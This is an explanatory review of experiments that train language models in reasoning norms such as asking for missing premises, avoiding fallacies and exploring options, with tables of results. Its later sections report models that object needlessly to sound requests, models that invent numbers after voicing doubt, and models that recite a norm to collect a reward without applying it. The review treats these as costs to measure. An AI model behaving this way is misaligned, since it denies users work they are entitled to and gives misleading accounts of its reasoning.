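If x is the game so far with the ordinary instructions, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's text, training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The loss is small when the student assigns a high probability to each of the teacher's tokens. Since only the teacher was given the advice, the student has to learn to act as if it had been given the advice too.

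The table shows the share of games that two Qwen3 models solved before and after learning from their own prompted games. The number games used new sets of rules, and neither model had trained on blickets.

| Model and game | Ordinary instructions | With the advice | After training, without the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number game | 21% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B, number game | 41% | 61% | 64% |
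| Qwen3-8B, blickets | 32% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, blickets | 57% | 86% | 77% |

In the number game, training worked about as well as the advice, although the smaller model's improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. In the blicket games, only the larger model clearly improved with training, and the advice helped it more than training did. When the trained model also received the advice, it solved 85% of blicket games, so training added nothing beyond the advice.

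Some of the improvement may come from practice at the game. Qwen3-8B went from solving 21% to 44% after learning from the larger model's games without the advice, with no significant rise in its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. Learning from games with the advice brought it to 59%. The difference between 44% and 59% is the best evidence that the model learned something from the advice itself. At blickets, though, the two versions solved 36% and 38%.

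The researchers also tested the trained models on competition mathematics. They gave each model up to six attempts at a problem and told it whenever its answer was wrong. Qwen3-8B solved 33% of the problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition, before training and 60% afterwards. On a harder set, its score rose from 30% to 40%. Qwen3-32B gained seven points on AIME 2025 and two on the harder set, which could be chance.

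This result is interesting because the training contained only number games. But a model that has been told its answer is wrong has already been prompted to look for another, so the test doesn't show whether training made the model question its own answers.

### Training against fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues trained models to write fewer fallacious arguments with a method they call fallacy-informed preference optimisation (FIPO). They first fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral on 1,968 short arguments. ChatGPT then wrote four versions of each argument, each with a different type of fallacy, which gave 7,872 pairs of one sound and one fallacious argument.

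The training loss has two parts:

loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss

The preference loss falls as the model gives the sound argument a higher probability and the fallacious one a lower probability. For the classification loss, the researchers attach a small classifier to the model's internal activity at the end of each argument. The classifier has to label the sound argument as sound and name the type of fallacy in the other:

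classification loss = −[w₀ log P(sound | sound argument) + wₖ log P(type k | fallacious argument)]

The weight wₖ is the share of training fallacies of type k, so mistakes about common fallacies add more to the loss. Faulty generalisations make up 18% of these fallacies. If the classifier assigns a 50% probability to the correct label for one of them, that adds 0.18 × 0.69, or about 0.12, to the loss. At 90%, it adds about 0.02. The constant λ sets how much the classification matters compared with the preference.

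The researchers tested the models on 400 new topics without mentioning fallacies in the prompt, and GPT-4 judged the results. "Before" refers to models already fine-tuned on ordinary arguments.

| Arguments containing | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fallacy | 34.5% | 17% | 32.5% | 19.5% |
| A faulty generalisation | 27.5% | 7% | 23% | 9.5% |
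| Any other fallacy | 7% | 10% | 9.5% | 10% |

All of the improvement came from a drop in faulty generalisations. Other fallacies did not become rarer, and appeals to emotion more than doubled in both models, though they remained uncommon. The classification loss contributed a good deal, since the same preference training without it left Llama-2 at 28% and Mistral at 30%.

On 100 topics from a different debate collection, Llama-2's fallacy rate fell from 58% to 45%, mainly because the model stopped giving irrelevant arguments. Faulty generalisations stayed about as common (17% and 18%). If training had taught the model to avoid overgeneralising, they should have become less common here too. GPT-4's labelling may be partly responsible, because GPT-4 often labelled an argument a faulty generalisation when the researchers saw a false cause.

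A model could also avoid fallacies by writing arguments too vague to be wrong. When people compared Llama-2's arguments from before and after the training, they preferred the later ones 46% of the time and the earlier ones 23% of the time, so the arguments probably hadn't become worse.

### Rewarding what works

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the results, not the examples of good behaviour that imitation needs. Schmied and colleagues used it to train the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on the game with coloured buttons, in which the larger 27B version often calculated the right choice and then pressed another button. At each step, the model wrote some reasoning and chose a button, and its reward was the payout. It lost five points if it didn't name a valid button. A second penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

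After training, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. In games with ten buttons, the 2B model tried about 40% of the buttons before training and about half afterwards. When the researchers added a bonus of one point for each new button, it tried about 70%. The bonus rewards exploration immediately, whereas the payout rewards it only if the model finds a better button in time to benefit.

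The written reasoning also mattered. A 2B model trained to answer without written reasoning did barely as well as the untrained model did with it. Training models to imitate the standard program for this game was more effective than reinforcement learning. These models did about as well as the program itself, whether or not their training examples included its calculations.

The paper says that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but the researchers measured that gap in the untrained 27B model and trained the two smaller ones. Their main results don't show how often a trained model works out the right button and then presses a different one. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the trained models learned to explore more.

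### Learning to ask for missing information

Suppose a user has a living room 6 metres long and asks how many 60-centimetre tiles it needs. The answer also depends on the room's width, so a good reply asks for it. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of incomplete mathematics problems. Five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, asked for the missing information in roughly a quarter of cases unprompted and in about half when instructed to.

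The researchers then fine-tuned the Qwen3-8B base model on DeepSeek-R1's answers to sound and incomplete problems. The trained model asked a question about 78% of problems with a missing premise, but also about 4% of the sound problems in an easier set and 13% in a harder one. A version trained only on incomplete problems asked a question every time, even when nothing was missing.

Including DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the examples helped with sound problems but hurt with incomplete ones. On the easier set, the model solved 81% of sound problems instead of 73%, but asked about the gap in only 57% of problems with a missing premise. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to work around the gap, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the knitting problem.

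Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, used reinforcement learning, with a second model playing the user and answering questions. The trained model received these rewards:

| Problem | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Gives the correct answer | 1 |
| Sound | Asks a needless question | −0.5 |
| Incomplete | Asks a question | 0.5 |
| Incomplete | Gives the correct final answer | 1 |

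Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 45% of the incomplete problems after an exchange with the simulated user, and training raised this to 86%. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 0.15% to 74%. On harder problems from a different source, Qwen3-8B improved from 17% to 60%.

Training also changed the effect of the chain of thought. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved fewer incomplete problems with a chain of thought than without one (45% versus 56%). Afterwards, it solved slightly more (86% versus 82%). The extra reasoning had gone into forcing an answer before training, but afterwards it seems to have helped the model find what was missing.

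These improvements are large, but they don't measure the disposition to ask unprompted, because the prompt always told the model to ask for any information it needed. Huang and colleagues likewise tested their trained models only with such an instruction. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B asked about fewer than 1% of incomplete problems even with the instruction, so training either got it to follow an instruction it hadn't been following or gave it a skill it lacked.

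Song and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer. They trained models to say "I don't know" to a small number of unanswerable mathematics problems mixed into ordinary training. The models then gave the same reply to many factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. Llama 3.1 8B gave it to 70% of these questions and Qwen2.5-7B to 94%, compared with 1% for each after ordinary training. Again, the models' prompt included an instruction to say so if they didn't know.

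### Teaching principles and the reasons for them

Examples and rewards show a model what to do in particular cases. Developers have also trained models on the text of the rules the models should follow. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model a safety policy and a user's request, and the model wrote reasoning that applied the policy. They kept the best responses and removed the policy from the prompt before fine-tuning on them. This resembles the training with Think-in-Opposites, except that the model also learned to recall the rule in its chain of thought. They then used reinforcement learning with a judge that could see the policy.

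The method made models better at refusing harmful requests while also reducing needless refusals. But the policies it taught covered what a model should help with, not reasoning habits such as looking for other causes or consulting a base rate.

OpenAI's broader set of rules is the Model Spec, which it calls "our formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, and says OpenAI was exploring training methods to teach models why the principles matter.

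These values also mainly concern conduct. Honesty and transparency come closest to a reasoning norm, since they apply when a model detects a contradiction but leaves it out of the answer. They would do little if the model never detected the contradiction.

Teaching the reasons behind reasoning norms might still help. Suppose a model learns only the rule "consider other causes before blaming a change". It might question a memo about a redesign that the company tested on a random half of its visitors. The reason for the rule is that something else may have changed at the same time. A model that used this reason could see that a random test largely removes the worry, because anything else that changed would have affected both halves.

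Training models on the reasons for these norms may only improve their explanations, since they can already give the reasons for most of them when asked. One could test this directly by training one copy of a model on the rule, another on the rule with its reason, and a third on examples alone, then asking all three for ordinary memos to see which follow the rule unprompted.

### Is training better than a reminder?

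A reminder is the obvious alternative, because anyone can add one to a prompt. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, compared the two on mathematics problems with a missing premise. They observed that models often express doubt early and then carry on with an invented number, so they designed a reward for asking promptly:

reward for asking = r × 0.5ⁿ

Here r is the full reward and n is the number of turns the model used before it asked. Asking at once earns the full reward, and asking after one failed attempt earns half. The model also receives a reward for solving the completed problem and a penalty for asking about a sound one. Half of the training problems were sound.

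The table shows the share of incomplete problems that each model identified.

| Model | No hint | Hint that information may be missing | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% | 45.7% | 64.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.5% |

For every model except Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hint alone produced more than four fifths of the improvement that reinforcement learning did. But reinforcement learning also helped the models solve the problems. Qwen2.5-3B solved 73.5% of them after reinforcement learning, compared with 54.9% with the hint. The identification rates may be somewhat inflated, because a model had up to four turns and received negative feedback whenever it tried to solve an incomplete problem. Some models may have recognised the gap only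 after that feedback.

A warning in the prompt also worked about as well as training against fallacies. With the warning, Llama-2 and Mistral models that had not had this training wrote fallacies in 21% and 18% of their arguments, close to the rates after FIPO. The comparison is rough because the topics were different.

The researchers wrote these reminders knowing which norm the task required. A company writing a system prompt doesn't have that advantage, because the same prompt has to serve users who want recipes, contracts and sales memos. It could list many norms, like the crib sheet that failed to help eighth graders find lapses, or give general advice, like the instruction to think carefully that didn't help models with business forecasts. Neither would necessarily work as well as a hint that information may be missing.

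Developers can easily inspect, change and remove a reminder, and they can try one before spending anything on training. But a reminder only works when it is in the prompt, and many people use models through products whose system prompts lack instructions about reasoning or require brief answers. Training is more useful for these people if the model keeps the habit under such prompts, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

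### The costs of objecting too often

Training a model to object can make it object to sound requests. After Wang and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-1.7B asked questions about 97% of incomplete problems and 5.9% of sound ones. At those rates, more than half of its questions would be needless if only 5% of requests lacked something important, though the balance seems good if half of all problems are incomplete.

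The method of training matters here. Fine-tuning alone made Llama 3.2 3B ask needless questions about 31% of sound problems, while reinforcement learning alone, with its penalty for such questions, led to 8%. The right penalty depends on the use. If a needed question is worth b to the user and a needless one costs c, asking is worthwhile when the chance p that something is missing satisfies

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

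When a user asks about a medical dose, failing to ask for a missing detail may be 50 times as harmful as asking an unnecessary question, so the model should ask whenever the chance that a detail is missing is above about 2%. For a party invitation, the two mistakes may be equally bad, so the model should ask only when something is probably missing. A model trained with the same penalties for every request may learn a threshold that suits neither case.

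Training can also make models worse at solving sound problems. In Song and colleagues' experiment, adding unanswerable problems to the training data lowered accuracy by as much as five points on school word problems and ten on a set of 40 competition problems. Needless refusals may account for some of the drop. Training a model to criticise its own reasoning has a similar drawback. *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (2026) reports that models, particularly smaller ones, may change the problem or assume errors that don't exist when they criticise their own reasoning.

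Better reasoning habits don't always make answers longer. After reinforcement learning, Qiu and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 376 tokens instead of 1,271, because it stopped trying to solve problems that had no solution. But looking for counterexamples takes extra work, and the Think-in-Opposites prompt made Qwen3-8B write 58% more per turn in the number game.

A model may also learn to recite a norm without using it, for example by warning of confirmation bias in a memo that still leaves out the January figures. Training can encourage this if it rewards the form of a good answer. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.5 for any question about an incomplete problem, whether or not the question was useful. When the problems also contained a distracting detail, Qwen3-1.7B asked questions about 93% of them but solved only 41%. The model solved 86% of sound problems, so weak arithmetic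 can't explain most of this difference, and many times the model probably asked for the wrong thing.

One remedy is to give the reward only if the result is also good. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to draft a plan before searching scientific papers for an answer. They rewarded a plan only if the final answer was correct. But the reward didn't depend on whether the model had followed the plan, so a model could ignore its plan and still be rewarded for both the plan and the answer if the answer was correct. For a norm such as seeking counterevidence, the reward would have to depend on what the model looked up and whether the answer took account of it.

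### What would be convincing evidence?

A convincing experiment would test the trained model without reminding it to apply reasoning norms, and would include new kinds of task and norms that the training didn't cover. It would also count how often the model objects needlessly. Each experiment so far meets only some of these conditions.

| Experiment | Tested without a reminder | Furthest transfer tested | Needless objections counted |
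|---|---|---|---|
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Yes | Blickets, and retrying failed mathematics | No |
| Mouchel and colleagues | Yes | A different collection of debate topics | No |
| Huang and colleagues | No | Mathematics from other sources | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Harder mathematics | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No | Factual questions | Only as lost accuracy |

The trained models also had at most 32 billion parameters. A method that helps models this small may help the leading models of late 2026 less, because those may already have the habit or may have learned strong competing habits.

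A better experiment could train a model to question premises and look for counterexamples, then ask it for memos, letters and reports that require it to consider base rates or other causes. The researchers would need to train a second copy on the same number of ordinary answers to the same training tasks, to see how much of any improvement came from practice alone. They would also need to test the original model with a reminder to apply the norms, because training may not be worth its cost if it works no better than the reminder.

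It would also help to test the trained model with a reminder. Suppose the original model questions 20% of flawed memos without a reminder and 60% with one, and the trained model questions 50% without a reminder. If the trained model questions 90% with a reminder, the gap is still 40 points, and training has mainly improved the skill. If it questions 60% with a reminder, the gap has shrunk to 10 points, and the model now uses most of the skill it already had. Either result would be disappointing if the share of sound memos it questions had risen from 5% to 35%.
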